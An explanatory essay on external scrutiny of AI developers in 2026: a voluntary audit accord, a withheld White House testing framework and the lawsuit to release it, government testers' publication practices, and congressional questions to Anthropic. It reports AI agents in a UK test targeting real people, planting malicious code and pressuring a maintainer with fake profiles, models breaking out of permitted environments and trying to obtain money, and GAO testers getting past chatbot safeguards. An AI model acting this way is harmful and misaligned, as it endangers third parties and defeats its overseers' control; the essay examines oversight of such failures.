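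Readers may also expect too much from an audit. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud but auditors promise much less. A developer that advertised a level 1 audit without explaining the level would encourage the same mistake.

### Six companies and a December deadline

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to four layers of control, including an independent external auditor or evaluator.

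CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House set dates on 3 December. The companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review their compliance.

The auditors will report to that committee, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Neither the four commitments nor the December deadlines require anyone to publish an audit report or specify how much the auditor may see. An auditor could therefore tell the board that a company's monitoring was failing while customers knew only that it had an auditor. Under the Illinois law, the public will at least get a summary of each audit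 starting in 2028.

### The framework Washington won't release

Government testers don't depend on developers for their income, and they can use classified knowledge. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the framework for these reviews by early August.

According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the framework should set the confidentiality and security rules for the government's access and identify the "trusted partners" who will also get models early. The order classified the method for measuring models' hacking abilities and the threshold for deciding which models to cover, but not the framework itself. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration still had no plans to publish the framework.

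The government and the companies can also keep the results secret, and they don't even have to say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but the public has no results to check that description against.

The White House argued that some of the testing legitimately needs to be secret for national security. It also defended keeping unclassified details private. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports a spokesperson saying that being unclassified didn't mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone". A Semafor columnist suggested a stronger reason for secrecy. An early look at new models could help the government with cyberattack and defence, and it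 would want to keep that advantage private. But the columnist also pointed out that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy around the White House's AI framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Fortune reported. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for the framework's release, according to Semafor. The consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute both signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

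Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that sued for the documents, fears favouritism. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, accuses the administration of using its regulatory power to play companies off against one another, and says the reviews let it decide which products reach customers. In a statement quoted by PBS, however, the White House called the process voluntary and said it was not overseeing all new models. Outsiders would need to read the framework to tell who is right.

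### What the records request produced

Protect Democracy made its freedom-of-information request on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. Two weeks later it received 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) says he learned little beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions.

The group then narrowed its request to the framework, the approved partners, the legal authority for the reviews, and the terms for joining a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite an agreement reached in September.

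Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the Vaughn index that the government did supply. The government withheld the entire framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, citing national security, a cybersecurity law and the privacy of internal deliberations. Another 28 records, nearly all emails, tell AI companies which partners may have early access to a model. The government says it derived those names from confidential customer lists. It cited a draft executive order as the legal authority, and withheld that too. The index lists no record of the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

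The government has a good case for protecting the partners' names, since spies could use them to find out who holds an unreleased model that is good at hacking. It is harder to see why every one of the framework's seven pages would be dangerous to release. Officials could presumably disclose how a company appeals against a decision, or what happens if a model does badly, without revealing any tests. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal, and the framework does not appear to have been released since.

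Bot Mutiny also noticed that two different entries in the index have the page number 022. The mistake is trivial, but an outsider found it within a week because Protect Democracy had put the index online.

### Testers who publish more

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published assessments of AI models until June. Officials told it to stop while they carried out Trump's order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. It continued to test models internally. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre was still not publishing its research, and that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or tone down the centre's findings, which outsiders would find very hard to detect while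 the centre publishes nothing.

The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of the UK AI Security Institute. The UK institute has been more open about at least one embarrassing result. On 4 August, it revealed that agents powered by Claude Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during one of its cybersecurity tests, as the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) recounts. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure its maintainer.

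Other British results reach the public through the developers, which gives the developers some control over what readers see. Anthropic's June system card, for example, includes the institute's finding on safety research. Readers can't tell from either route how many results the institute has kept private, so its openness about one incident is encouraging but doesn't establish that it publishes everything important.

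The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for the US Congress, has shown that an American agency can publish findings without the dangerous parts. In spring 2026 its investigators covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They got past the safeguards and obtained information useful for an attack from each one in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO described the two kinds of attack and its results in general terms, withheld its prompts and methods, and did not name individual platforms in its detailed findings.

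Readers can also see how the companies responded. Anthropic argued that GAO had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the platforms, and GAO agreed. A customer who read only that all four platforms had failed might have concluded that they were equally unsafe.

### Two hundred readers inside the company

Under section 4 of Anthropic's policy, at least 200 employees get each unredacted risk report, and they know things an auditor might never ask about. An engineer who reads that a safeguard covers all internal traffic may remember a system it doesn't cover.

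Staff can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously, and at least one of the people they can report to is an executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's chain of command. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. However, it doesn't give them permission to publish redacted text, and the policy doesn't specify how Anthropic chooses the 200.

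Wide circulation inside the company did not quickly expose the contractor gap. All staff with regular clearance were due to get the full report in February, but the filters stayed off until April. Perhaps nobody who knew about the platforms read the report closely, or those who did missed the connection. Employees also tend to share assumptions about which parts of the company matter that an outsider may not share.

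### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress can ask a company questions in public, so everyone can see which ones it avoids. Twenty-two members signed the August letter, which asked Anthropic 17 questions about its three hacking incidents. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026), the Texas representative who led the effort, complained that the company's reply did not fully answer most of them.

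Besides the logs and the scope of its review, Casar said Anthropic had left these matters unresolved:

- how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its permitted environment, and whom Anthropic had told
- which internal systems a compromised model could reach
- how one model had tried to obtain money, and how close it came
- when staff must report such an incident to the company's leaders, the government or the victims
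- what Anthropic still didn't know about each incident.

Anthropic could answer most of these with a number or a short description. The exception is the list of reachable systems, which could help an intruder, so Anthropic would have good reason to give it to Congress privately.

Anthropic had blamed the incidents on operational failures, partly because the models wrote that they thought the internet was simulated. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar cited the company's own research, which had found that models' written reasoning often omits what drives their behaviour. The members' most searching question was whether Anthropic had tested the models' beliefs in some other way, such as by running the tasks again under different conditions. According to Casar, Anthropic described follow-up experiments but gave very little information about the results. It did publish the transcript of the Mythos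 5 incident that month, which met part of the demand for logs.

The letters could not force Anthropic to answer, but Congress may soon apply more pressure. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both houses in January and that incoming committee chairs have promised investigations. A committee could subpoena the logs and have experts read the sensitive parts in private. It would still have to know what to ask for, and the August questions were so specific because Anthropic had already published an account of the incidents.

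Companies can also learn from one another's public reports. Casar notes that Anthropic began searching its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic found three break-ins, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed for about three months. An auditor working for both companies might have passed on a general warning, but a confidentiality agreement could have kept it from explaining what had gone wrong at OpenAI.
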